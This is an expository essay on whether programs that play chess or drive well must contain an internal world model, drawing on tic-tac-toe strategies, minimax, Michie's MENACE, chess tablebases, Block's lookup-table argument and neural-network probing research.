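# Whether a program that excels at chess or driving must have an internal model of its domain

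## The argument and what "internal model" means

An internal model is something inside a person, animal or machine that represents part of its surroundings and affects what it does. A driver who slows down because a child has just run behind a parked van is using one, since the driver can no longer see the child but still acts as though the child were there. Artificial intelligence researchers mostly use the term "world model", and they have disagreed for decades about whether a program needs one to do well at demanding tasks such as chess or driving.

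In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by imitation. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to future situations before they arise. A person translates an outside event into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into the world, as when an engineer concludes on paper that a bridge will bear a train. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, whether or not the two look alike. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of various frequencies into a sum that closely follows the height of the water. Craik also expected every such model to break down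 at some point, because it is a different thing from what it models.

He proposed this as a hypothesis about brains, and allowed that a mind might also work in other ways. A stronger, popular argument is that such a model is necessary. Its proponents usually say that a few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, but nothing so simple could play world-class chess or drive through a city, so a program that does either must have a model of its domain. The argument has four premises.

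1. The domain has far too many situations for anyone to store an answer for each.
2. No manageable set of rules of thumb does well across them.
3. The program does well even in situations it has never met.
4. The only way left to do this is to represent the situation and how it changes.

Therefore the program has an internal model.

A rule of thumb here, such as "take an undefended piece", picks or scores an action from features of the current situation without working out what would follow. A lookup table is a stored list with an action for every situation.

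The version of the argument that uses tic-tac-toe and chess has no particular author, but parts of the argument appear in specific sources. A forum post, *Shallow vs. Deep Thinking*, argues for premise 1 in chess on the grounds that there are at least 10^120 possible games, too many to memorise. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, gives the whole argument in general terms, without either game. It argues that some part of the system has to model the environment because, unlike an imaginary infinite table of answers, memory and training data are finite, and stored answers fail in situations unlike any in the table. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion through a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals over several steps. Its lay summary makes a comparison with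 a person who has to learn a mental model of a chess board, its moves and the opponent.

### Where the premises hold

The argument works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of alternatives and good grounds for rejecting each one. Those grounds are missing for tic-tac-toe. Nine squares with three possible contents each allow at most 19,683 arrangements, and any computer can store a good move for each, so premise 1 is false. Premise 2 is also false, because a short set of rules is enough to play well. Premise 3 need not hold, because a program can have encountered every position.

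In chess, premise 1 is the least contentious. (The figure of 10^120 overstates the size of the table because it counts games, while a table needs only one entry per position, and many games share positions.) People argue about premises 2 and 4, and understanding why requires knowing how they measure strength.

An Elo rating summarizes a player's results against other rated players. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the system predicts that A will take a share of the points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. Equal ratings give one half, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The formula uses only rating differences, which are meaningful only among players who have faced one another, directly or through common opponents. Plus' *robots play games* puts the best humans at about 2800, the chess engine Stockfish at 3226 and DeepMind's AlphaZero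 near 3500. These figures are older and give the order of magnitude. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) shows how much a rating depends on its pool. The same chess network scored 2268 in an internal tournament with deterministic play and 1367 in another where moves were chosen partly by chance. According to the paper, only the order of the players and the gaps between them can be interpreted in the second tournament. Because an Elo rating comes entirely from results, two programs with nothing in common internally can have the same rating.

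ZME Science's *new chess ai achieves top human performance* describes a Google DeepMind network with 270 million adjustable numbers, learned from 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, which is chess on a short clock, without a separate search procedure to explicitly generate and compare many lines of play. That rating is consistent with two interpretations. The network could be a huge collection of rules of thumb, which would make premise 2 false for chess. One could also argue that 270 million numbers are not a "manageable set of rules", and that something like a model may have formed among them.

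Driving divides people along similar lines. Nobody proposes a table with an entry for every possible camera image, but according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks held by the late 1980s that "the world is its own best model". Anyone who agrees with him about driving will reject premise 4. On the other side, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, uses a photograph of a street scene with several people and a dog near a crosswalk. A human driver sees at once why each of them is behaving as they do, and can guess what will happen next and what would happen if someone honked. The example illustrates well what a rich model is for, but it does not establish that a car needs one to get past the crosswalk safely. The University of York describes a broad shift in robotics and autonomous driving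 from systems that react to systems with internal models. This is evidence that engineers find such models useful, but it does not show whether they had an alternative.

Premise 3 is ambiguous because "situations it has never met" can mean two things. The situations can be new but similar to those the program learned from, as chess positions are in almost every game, or they can involve a change to the domain itself, which is a harder test. Mitchell describes a system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball at bricks, with great skill. When researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels, the system's performance collapsed. Apparently it had learned patterns of pixels and nothing that corresponded to a paddle. Its earlier scores showed no sign of this, so anyone who appeals to premise 3 should say how new the situations were.

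### Three claims in one conclusion

"The program has an internal model" can mean at least three things, and they differ in strength.

Saying that a program has an internal model may mean that it has a state representation. The state is the complete situation of the domain at one moment, for instance a chess position together with the side to move. A state representation is something inside the program from which an observer can read off the state. The claim may instead mean that the program has a transition model, which gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for a given state and action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward, normally reserve the term "world model" for a transition model. Finally, the claim may mean that the program uses a transition model for look-ahead, choosing its actions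 by working out what would follow from them.

Mitchell illustrates the difference with a scale of solar system models from Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT. At the bottom is a lookup table, which holds fixed answers to fixed questions and which Mitchell hesitates to call a model at all. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where Mercury and Earth will stand relative to each other tomorrow. Predicting that requires an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets. Predicting what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The map is a state representation, while the orrery and the simulator both contain transitions, though the orrery can run only in the one way its maker built it to run.

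A program can have a state representation without a transition model, or a transition model that it doesn't use for look-ahead. If it holds the exact board in memory and chooses moves by rules of thumb, it has only a state representation. A chess program must compute the position after each candidate move, if only to check that the move does not leave its own king open to capture, but it could then choose among the legal moves by a rule about the present position. Look-ahead requires both a state representation and a transition model in some form, because working out the consequences of an action requires a starting point and a way of getting from one state to the next.

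The transition model can be divided further. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates systems that predict one step from systems that chain predictions into long simulated sequences and compare candidate plans. Errors that hardly matter over one step can accumulate over twenty. In chess, the rules determine exactly what position follows a player's own move, but they only limit how the opponent may reply. A program might therefore model the results of its own moves perfectly and the opponent's replies only roughly. People who say that a chess program "has a model of the game" seldom make clear whether they mean the opponent too.

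Premise 4 is about representing the situation and how it changes. Even if all four premises are true, they therefore establish only a state representation and a transition model, not look-ahead. The LessWrong essay similarly treats the need for a world model under certain conditions as a strong consequence of the reasoning, but does not infer goal-driven search, since a system might get from a represented state to a good action in some other way, "acting more like a calculator". Craik's small-scale model combined all three parts, which may be why it still feels natural to infer one from another.

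### A definition that experiments can test

For a program written by hand, we can answer the question by reading the code. It is harder to answer for a neural network, which is a long calculation arranged in layers, with many adjustable constants called weights. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an automatic procedure gradually changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers produce while processing a particular input are called activations. Anyone who has the network can print them all out, but they are not labeled with what they represent.

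Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", offer a definition for this setting. Let W be the world, X the input and Y the output. An observation function α turns the world into input, as a camera does. Now cut the network in the middle, so that a first part f₁ takes the input to the activations Z at some layer and a second part f₂ takes these activations on to the output. The activations contain a world model if there is a space M, a function φ from W to M and a function g from Z to M such that

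φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every w in W, or in practice for nearly every one. There are two routes from the world to M, in other words, and both have to arrive at the same point. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a real living room, X the camera image, Y the commands to the motors and M the robot's place on a floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the place on the plan; that is φ. A researcher can also compute a place from the network's activations; that is g. If the two marks coincide wherever the robot goes, the activations contain the plan.

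Both φ and g must be simple in a sense fixed beforehand, which for g often means being a weighted sum. Without that restriction, the definition would be empty, because one could choose any g and call its output M.

Li and colleagues add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. For example, suppose a network receives a game of tic-tac-toe as 81 numbers, one for each combination of turn and square, with a 1 if a player marked that square on that turn and a 0 otherwise. Let +1 stand for a cross, −1 for a nought and 0 for an empty square, and let crosses begin. The value of the centre square is then the sum of its entries for the odd turns minus the sum of its entries for the even turns, and the same goes for the other squares. Weighted sums of the input therefore give the whole board, so finding the board in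 the network's activations would not show that the network had learned a world model. In chess, a move from f3 to b7 may leave a bishop or a queen on b7, depending on which piece an earlier move brought to f3, and no fixed weighted sum of the moves can express that dependence. If a weighted sum of the activations does give the position, the network has done some of the computation needed to work it out.

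In their usage, an "emergent" world model also cannot simply be part of the requested output. A network whose task is to print the board will unsurprisingly represent the board somewhere inside it.

An internal model is "causal" if the output depends on it. Suppose a function h extracts some aspect A of the output from Y. Then a function φ₂ from M to A must predict this aspect from the model alone: h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)). This condition matters because activations can hold a perfect copy of the state in a part that the later layers never use. Such a copy would be a state representation, but not an internal model in the sense the argument needs, since the program's choices would not depend on it.

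Two experimental tools correspond to these conditions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, such as which piece stands on a given square. It serves as g. Researchers train it on positions where they know the answer and test it on others. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in accessible form, unless the probe is powerful enough to compute the answer itself. One check, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work on probing, is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does equally well.

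An intervention tests whether a network's output depends on the state that a probe reads from its activations. Researchers change the activations partway through a calculation, so that the probe would read a different state, and see whether the output changes to match the altered state. The clearest small example that Li and colleagues discuss is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its makers found a single neuron, one number among the activations, that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network produced negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron models one fact about the reviewer and affects the output, but it is far from enough to determine the next character.

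Few networks will satisfy the equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept good approximations. They add that a network that fits the definition only roughly may be combining a world model with assorted heuristics. The rival account explains strong performance by heuristics alone. Quanta Magazine describes today's generative systems as "bags of heuristics", scores of disconnected rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. Li and colleagues' definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network that meets every condition therefore has a state representation on which its output depends, but it may or may not have a transition model.

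### What the program receives

Whether it is an achievement for a program to represent the state of its domain depends on the program's input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard framework, in which the world is in some state at each step, the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of that state, and a policy maps the history of observations and actions to the next action. If the agent sees the full state and the environment is fixed and familiar, the policy doesn't need the history, because the current state contains everything relevant.

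A chess network that receives the board as input is given the state, so a probe that finds the pieces in its early layers has found what the researchers put in. The open question about such a network is whether it looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) is about whether moves further down a line of play influence the network's present choice.

A network that receives only a list of moves must either reconstruct the position or manage without it. The full list determines the position, but no single move does, and working out the position requires applying the rules of movement and capture. Finding a representation of the position inside such a network would therefore be informative, which explains researchers' interest in Othello-GPT, a network that was given only lists of moves from the board game Othello.

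In driving, even the complete record of the input may not determine the state, because no camera shows the child behind the van. Partial observability means that the present input does not determine the state, and it can make a trivial game difficult. *AI in arbitrary world* (2012) hides tic-tac-toe behind a panel of lamps that reveal only part of the game's internal state, and maintains that most people cannot cope with it, even though they know the game. A player in that world has to build a model first. The familiar comparison of tic-tac-toe with chess and driving attributes the difference to the size of the domain, although the domains also differ in how much the program can see.

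### Three senses of "must"

The last ambiguity is in the word "must". Saying that a program must have a model may be a logical claim that no possible program could perform so well without one. That claim is false whenever the program can receive only finitely many different inputs, because a lookup table could store a response to each. Li and colleagues observe that one could easily write a program that perfectly predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. A similar table is possible in principle for chess, though it would be enormous, and for driving, given cameras of finite resolution and journeys of finite length.

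Premise 1 therefore makes sense only if "must" refers to what is physically feasible. It then claims that no program that fits into a memory anyone could build, and answers in time, can perform that well without a model. The LessWrong essay gives the most explicit argument for this. It assumes that an action that works in one situation probably works in similar ones, and it imagines a memory filled with good answers for situations spread as widely as possible. If a new situation is still almost always too different from every stored one for a stored answer to work, then matching against the memory fails. This reasoning is sound, but the essay then says only that a structure with one component that infers the state and another that computes a response to it "seems plausible". An argument by elimination would also have to rule out the alternatives to that structure.

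Nim is a counterexample to the inference that a program must have a model if its domain has too many positions to store. Players take turns removing counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ten piles of up to 999,999 counters allow 10^60 positions, yet a simple calculation plays perfectly. The player writes the pile sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaves an even number of ones in every column. The rule uses only the present position and follows no line of play. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a small network plays Nim exactly over all 512 states of a small version, using a computed circuit and no table. No finite circuit turned up for Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, and the network there uses a lookup table, which is also exact over all 441 states. Since both networks play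 perfectly, only their construction distinguishes them. Nobody has found a rule like Nim's for chess, but that isn't enough to support the feasibility claim, which needs a reason to think that no compact substitute for a model exists.

"Must" can also mean that training on this kind of data, with a network of this size, generally produces a model because a model is the easiest way to reduce the errors. The LessWrong essay describes a "pressure" toward forming one. Zhu holds that a program can learn a policy without any explicit world model, but that good decisions often require it to capture relevant aspects of the environment implicitly. When the data allow an easier way to reduce the errors, training can produce that instead. One of Mitchell's examples is a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It did well partly because the malignant ones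 in its training set more often had a ruler lying next to them.

These three readings of "must" require different evidence. A single lookup table that performs well, however large, refutes the logical claim. To establish the feasibility claim, someone would have to prove a lower limit on the size of every program that plays well without a model. The claim about training is the only one that researchers can test by examining the insides of existing networks.

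## Why tic-tac-toe can be played perfectly by simple rules

Only 5,478 of the 19,683 arrangements of marks on a tic-tac-toe board can come up in a game, because players alternate, starting with X, and stop when someone completes a line. Counting rotations and mirror images as the same position leaves 765, of which 138 are finished games. There are more games than positions because players can reach the same position by different routes. The total is 255,168 games, or 26,830 if rotated and reflected games count once. If neither side makes a mistake, the game ends in a draw, so perfect play mostly means never losing.

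### Why a few rules are enough

A threat is a line that holds two of a player's marks and an empty square. The opponent can block one threat by taking the empty square. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* explains that the only way to win is therefore to trap a careless opponent with two threats at once, called a fork. A program that completes its own lines and blocks its opponent's, but otherwise moves at random, can still lose to a fork. MathWorks' *TicTacToe Magic* includes such a program and notes that a person can beat it.

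The best-known complete list of rules comes from a 1972 program by the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The player goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies.

1. Win: complete a line.
2. Block: stop the opponent from completing a line.
3. Fork: create two threats at once.
4. Block a fork: if the opponent could fork next turn in only one way, prevent it. If there are several ways, prevent them all with a move that also makes a threat. If no move does that, make a threat anyway, provided that the opponent's forced reply does not create a fork.
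5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side square.

The first player needs fewer rules. Rapaport (2002), in *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy*, reproduces a list of six by Albert Zobrist: win, block, fork, take a square where the opponent could fork, take a corner, take anything. Trying every possible reply shows that the first player never loses by following them. The second player would soon lose, because the rules call for another corner in reply to a corner opening, when only the centre avoids a forced loss.

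People seem to play in a similar way. In a 1993 study by the psychologists Kevin Crowley and Robert Siegler, young children played a series of games against a computer. According to *Flexible Strategy Use in Soar's Tic-Tac-Toe*, which describes a computer model of that study, the results suggested that children build up a hierarchy of rules with experience. *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1993) reports experiments on tic-tac-toe and equivalent games that look different. In one such game, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. How a game was presented affected which strategies people used, while planning had little effect.

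### The opposite corners

The squares are numbered from 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, so the corners are 1, 3, 7 and 9 and the centre is 5. In one example game, X opens on 1 and O follows Newell and Simon's list. O has nothing to complete or block and no fork is possible yet, so O takes the centre under rule 5. X then takes 9, the opposite corner.

O still has no line to complete, and O's mark blocks the diagonal between the two Xs. But X could now fork on 3, with threats on 2 and 6, or on 7, with threats on 4 and 8. No single move prevents both forks, so O has to make a threat, and the choice of square matters.

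O loses if it takes a corner. If O takes 3, for example, X has to block on 7, which threatens both 4 and 8, and O can block only one. If O takes a side square such as 2, X has to block on 8, which threatens only 7. O blocks on 7 and threatens 3. X blocks there and threatens 6, O blocks on 6 and threatens 4, and X fills the last square for a draw. Without the proviso at the end of rule 4, O could follow the list, make its threat from a corner, and lose.

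A program can apply the first three rules by inspecting the present board, even though they seem to concern the future. To find a fork, for example, it looks for an empty square where two lines cross, each with one of its own marks and none of the opponent's. Rule 4 may not count as a simple rule, because its proviso requires look-ahead, though only two moves deep. The program has to place an imaginary O on 3, find X's forced reply, place an imaginary X there and count the threats. It uses a transition model twice and chooses a move based on the result.

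A programmer could avoid this trap with a fixed pattern: if the opponent holds two opposite corners, you hold the centre and the other squares are empty, take a side. That is a rule of thumb in the strict sense, but it covers only this trap. Suppose instead that X opens in the centre, O takes corner 1 and X takes 9. X can now fork on 3, 6, 7 or 8, and O should take a corner rather than a side. If O takes side square 2, X blocks on 3 and threatens both 6 and 7. If O takes corner 3, X blocks on 2 and threatens only 8, which O can stop. A program built from patterns needs a separate one for each trap, while the proviso in rule 4 is general enough to cover both.

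So a programmer can write rule 4 as a short look-ahead or as a couple of stored exceptions, and the moves are the same either way. Somebody had to look ahead to find the exceptions, but the finished program doesn't have to repeat that work. Storing the exceptions is practical in tic-tac-toe because there are few of them, since the board has only eight lines and forced sequences are short.

### Three programs that never lose

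Consider three programs. One follows Newell and Simon's list, with rule 4 written as patterns so that it never looks ahead.

Another program uses a lookup table, which needs 627 entries if it leaves out the 138 finished positions and treats rotations and reflections as the same position. *Game-playing Programs* (2002), an encyclopedia article, describes how to fill such a table by retrograde analysis. This method starts with the finished positions, whose results are known from the rules, and works backwards, recording the value of each earlier position and the best move in it. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) would class the resulting program as strongly solving the game, because it gets the best available result from any position, whether or not it moves first and however well or badly both sides have played. Epstein calls producing such a solver for tic-tac-toe trivial.

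The last program uses minimax, a procedure that chooses the move with the best guaranteed result, assuming that the opponent also plays as well as possible. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player whose turn it is. If the opponent has just completed a line, V(p) = −1. If the board is full and nobody has a line, V(p) = 0. Otherwise,

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p′) over all positions p′ that a legal move can produce.

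The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is equally bad for the player. The program applies the definition to each p′, then to the positions that follow it, until every line of play reaches a finished game. It then passes the values back up to the current position.

*tic-tac-toe game*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Alberta, works through a position with X on 1 and 4, O on 3 and 7, and X to move. If X takes 2, 6, 8 or 9, O wins by completing the diagonal on 5, so each of those moves is worth −1 to X. If X takes 5, X threatens both 6 and 9 and wins whatever O does, so that move is worth +1. X therefore takes 5, the move with the highest value. Rule 2 of the rule list gives the same move simply because O is threatening to complete a line and X has to block it.

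According to the notes, a program that follows every continuation from the empty board would examine at most 986,410 positions, counting repeats. The exact number is 549,946, because many games end before the board is full. If the program stops considering alternatives as soon as it finds a winning move, it examines only 129,988 positions, according to the notes. A computer can easily handle any of these totals.

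All three programs have a state representation only because they are given the complete board. The rule list and the table have no transition model. The minimax program has one, which it uses to look ahead by generating the position that follows each move. There are also intermediate designs. *Game-playing Programs* points out that a formula can score tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from their features. A program with that formula generates only the positions one move ahead and picks the one with the highest score.

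The minimax program, the table and Newell and Simon's list of rules never lose at ordinary tic-tac-toe, but they differ in how easily they can be adapted if the rules change. In one variant, a player who completes a line loses. To adapt the minimax program, a programmer only has to change the value of a completed line from −1 to +1, since the legal moves and their effects on the board stay the same. The table would need new entries throughout, and following the first rule on Newell and Simon's list would lose the game immediately.

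### A learner made of matchboxes

In each of those cases, someone who understood the game wrote the rules, filled the table or programmed the transitions. A machine can also learn to play tic-tac-toe without acquiring a transition model. The British researcher Donald Michie built one from matchboxes and coloured beads because he had no easy access to a computer. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), he calls it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine.

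MENACE always moves first. Each box carries a drawing of one position in which it could be MENACE's turn, and each colour of bead stands for a square. A human operator finds the box that matches the board, shakes it, tilts it so that one bead rolls to the front, and plays the square that bead stands for. Treating rotations and reflections as the same position, Michie counted 287 positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives 304 in *Machine Learning Explained*: 1 for the first move, 12 for the second, 108 for the third and 183 for the fourth. (The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left.) A direct count agrees with the higher figure. Brooks calculates that MENACE would need 2,201 boxes without the use of symmetry, and it would have to learn the same lesson separately for each rotation and reflection. Michie built the knowledge of symmetry into the design, and the operator matches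 a rotated board to the right box.

Each box starts with equal numbers of beads for each available move, with four per move in the opening box, then three, two and one in the boxes for later turns. After a defeat, the operator removes the bead that MENACE played from each box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead and adds one of the same colour, and after a win the operator returns each bead and adds three. Late moves therefore change fastest. One defeat removes the only bead for MENACE's fourth move, so it never repeats that move in that position. The opening box starts with four beads each for a corner, a side and the centre, so a defeat reduces the chance of repeating the same opening only from 4 in 12 to 3 in 11. This makes sense because the last move before a defeat is more likely to be at fault than the first.

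Nothing in MENACE's boxes connects a position to the one that follows it. The players update the board on paper, and the operator looks up the box for the new position. A box full of gold beads shows that taking the centre has gone well from that position, but not why, or what the opponent is likely to do next. MENACE never works out the consequences of a move. Its moves still reflect their consequences because past results have changed the numbers of beads in each box.

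How well this method works is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Michie later simulated it on a computer, with some changes to the rewards. In two runs against an opponent that moved at random, the program never became infallible, which Michie blamed on rewards and punishments so strong that it settled on conclusions too early. When both sides learned, they played at nearly expert level after a few hundred games. Brooks notes that Michie originally reported MENACE winning most of its games after only 220, and that neither Brooks nor others who simulated the machine saw it do so well. He suspects that Michie trained it with carefully chosen games and then played rather randomly against it. A perfect opponent would never have lost to it, and the first player wins 59 per cent of games even when both sides move at random. MENACE is therefore good evidence that a machine can improve a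 great deal without a transition model, but the evidence that a machine can play perfectly without one comes from the rule list and the completed table.

Michie stated that the method depends on having few enough decision points to list individually. Brooks recalls that Martin Gardner, who described the machine in *Scientific American* in 1962, thought even simplified chess on a five-by-five board would need too many matchboxes.

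### What the results leave open

A program that draws every game against a perfect opponent could be using the rule list, the table or minimax. These methods may choose different moves. Newell and Simon's list always opens in the centre, for example, while minimax gives every opening the same value of 0 and needs some other way to choose between them. But if a program always makes the same move in the same position, a table with fewer than 5,478 entries can copy all its moves, and no record of its games could distinguish the program from the copy. An observer would have to look at the code, or change the rules and see how much of the program still worked.

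The rule list and the table refute the claim that skill always requires a transition model. They do not show that a particular program lacks one, since the minimax program plays just as well and has one. They also do not show that rules or tables would be enough in a larger game, because both depend on tic-tac-toe having few positions and short forced sequences.

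## Whether a stored table of moves could play world-class chess

A table for perfect tic-tac-toe needs only 627 entries. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon rejected as impractical a similar table for chess, a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for every position. He estimated that it would need about 64! / (32! (8!)^2 (2!)^6) entries, or roughly 10^43, which is the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on the board. He also rejected playing perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives (10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

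That formula ignores captures and promotions and allows pawns on squares they can never occupy. John Tromp gives a better estimate in *On the number of chess positions*. He and the chess programmer Peter Österlund drew a million arrangements at random from a larger set of known size. For each one, they produced either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can, as Tromp explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. About 5.6 per cent were legal, which puts the number of legal positions at (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44.

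No chess position has more than 218 legal moves, so one byte, which has 256 possible values, can identify a move by its place in a list of legal moves. The program would need the rules of chess to decode that byte. Two bytes could name the squares directly but would double the size of the table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses a terabit per cubic centimetre as a fairly realistic storage density in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). At that density, 4.8 × 10^44 bytes would take up about 4 × 10^27 cubic metres, nearly three times the volume of the Sun.

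Even if better technology could store each bit in a single silicon atom, the table would weigh about 1.8 × 10^20 kilograms, or 1/400 of the mass of the Moon. Filling it at a billion billion entries a second would take about a billion times the present age of the universe.

A program could work with fewer entries, because it only needs the positions that can arise when it follows its own table. Nobody knows how many such positions there are. Fixing one side's moves reduces the number of lines in a game tree to about the square root of the total. If the same were true of positions, about 2 × 10^22 would remain. Storing one byte for each would still take about ten million times as much space as the largest set of chess tables anyone is now planning.

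### Endgame tablebases

Tables do work near the end of a game, when few pieces are left. An endgame tablebase covers every position with a given set of pieces, counting the kings. Casselman, in *Looking ahead*, traces the principle behind it to a 1912 lecture by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who argued that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. A programmer can find out which by working backwards:

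1. List every arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move, and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. Go back one move from each lost position. Whoever could have made that move had a win, so mark the earlier position as won.
3. Go back one move from each newly won position. The player who made that move may have had a better one, so check all the legal moves. If every one of them leads to a position that is won for the opponent, mark the position as lost.
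4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, and a promotion leads to one with fewer pawns, so the programmer has to build the tables for those endings first.

*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free set of tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, the work of Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. The seven-piece tables cover about 420 trillion positions and take up roughly 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

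Shannon's dictionary stores a move for each position, but these tables store whether the position is won, drawn or lost, and how far away the next capture or pawn move is. A program that uses the tables has to generate its legal moves, look up the position that each one produces and choose the best. It therefore uses a transition model, the rules of chess, to look one move ahead.

Tablebases also contribute little to the strength of today's best programs. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a user reported a match of 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one with access to the tables for up to six pieces and one without. The copy without them scored 49.82 per cent. The difference of about one Elo point is within the margin of error.

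Only some eight-piece tables exist. Marc Bourzutschky had resolved a large number of eight-piece positions by 2022, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). In May 2026, de Man released a program that can in principle build the complete set on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). One of its first two tables, for four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours to build. But that table is up to 48 times smaller than others because it has identical pieces, and there are 2,520 tables to build. The largest ending, a rook, bishop, knight and pawn against a bishop and knight, has 87 trillion positions, according to Kirill Kryukov's *Tablebase suggestion* (2026).

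De Man expects the whole set to take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, about a hundred times as much as the seven-piece tables. He estimates that a single machine would need many decades to compute it, since the 792 endings with exactly one pawn could take a month each. Many people could share that work, so he sees storage as the main obstacle. Another programmer, Urban Koistinen, replied that he could afford to host the files and planned to attempt the calculation himself.

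The complete eight-piece set would cover about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, or about one in 10^28 of all legal chess positions. Each additional piece multiplies the work.

### Block's machine

A large enough table could imitate any program that always gives the same response to the same input. The philosopher Ned Block used this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence. He was arguing against a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

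Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions all make sense. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine always has a sensible answer, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

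Shannon's dictionary is the chess version of this machine. It is much smaller, because a good chess move depends almost entirely on the current position, while a good reply may depend on everything said so far. Block cites an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, compared with 4.8 × 10^44 positions in chess. Either table would respond as well as the player or speaker it copied, without containing anything that works out what follows from a move or a remark. Good behaviour therefore does not logically require a transition model. This conclusion doesn't depend on Block's view of intelligence, since anyone can check that the table contains no transitions.

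Block also tells a chess story, which a colleague assured him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and keeps relaying their moves. The grandmasters are effectively playing each other, so Jones is sure to score one point out of two. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating equal to his opponents', and Jones would earn it without knowing any chess or using a stored table of moves. He depends on getting moves from the grandmasters during the games, so a test of a program's ability must at least cut it off from outside help.

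### From limited memory to compression

The obvious objection to Block is that his machine could not exist. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that it is logically possible but argues that, under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, passing the Turing test would still be extremely strong statistical evidence against memorization.

Shieber's 2014 calculation uses generous assumptions to estimate how long a conversation a stored table could cover. Speech carries about 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Shieber allows one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, which he calls a gross overestimate of what matter can hold. Even so, a store as large as the age of the universe allows would be full after 37 seconds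 of conversation. The limit falls to 27 seconds because signals must also cross the store in time for the machine to answer.

Shieber's limit doesn't rule out a chess table, because at one bit per Planck volume, all 4.8 × 10^44 entries would fit into a space far smaller than a proton. The argument against a chess table therefore depends on what people can build, which makes it weaker than the argument against a table for long conversations. It still rules out such a table in any existing world-class chess program, because these programs run on ordinary computers with far too little memory.

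If each of M positions offered only two moves, there would be 2^M possible policies, but programs of n bits can produce at most 2^n of them. When n is much smaller than M, almost no policy can be reproduced by a program that short, even with a fair share of errors allowed. The weights of the DeepMind network trained on Stockfish's evaluations take up about 10^10 bits, while chess has around 10^44 positions. A program that small can play well across the whole range of positions only if the good moves in different positions are related, and if it compresses them by exploiting those relations instead of storing each answer separately.

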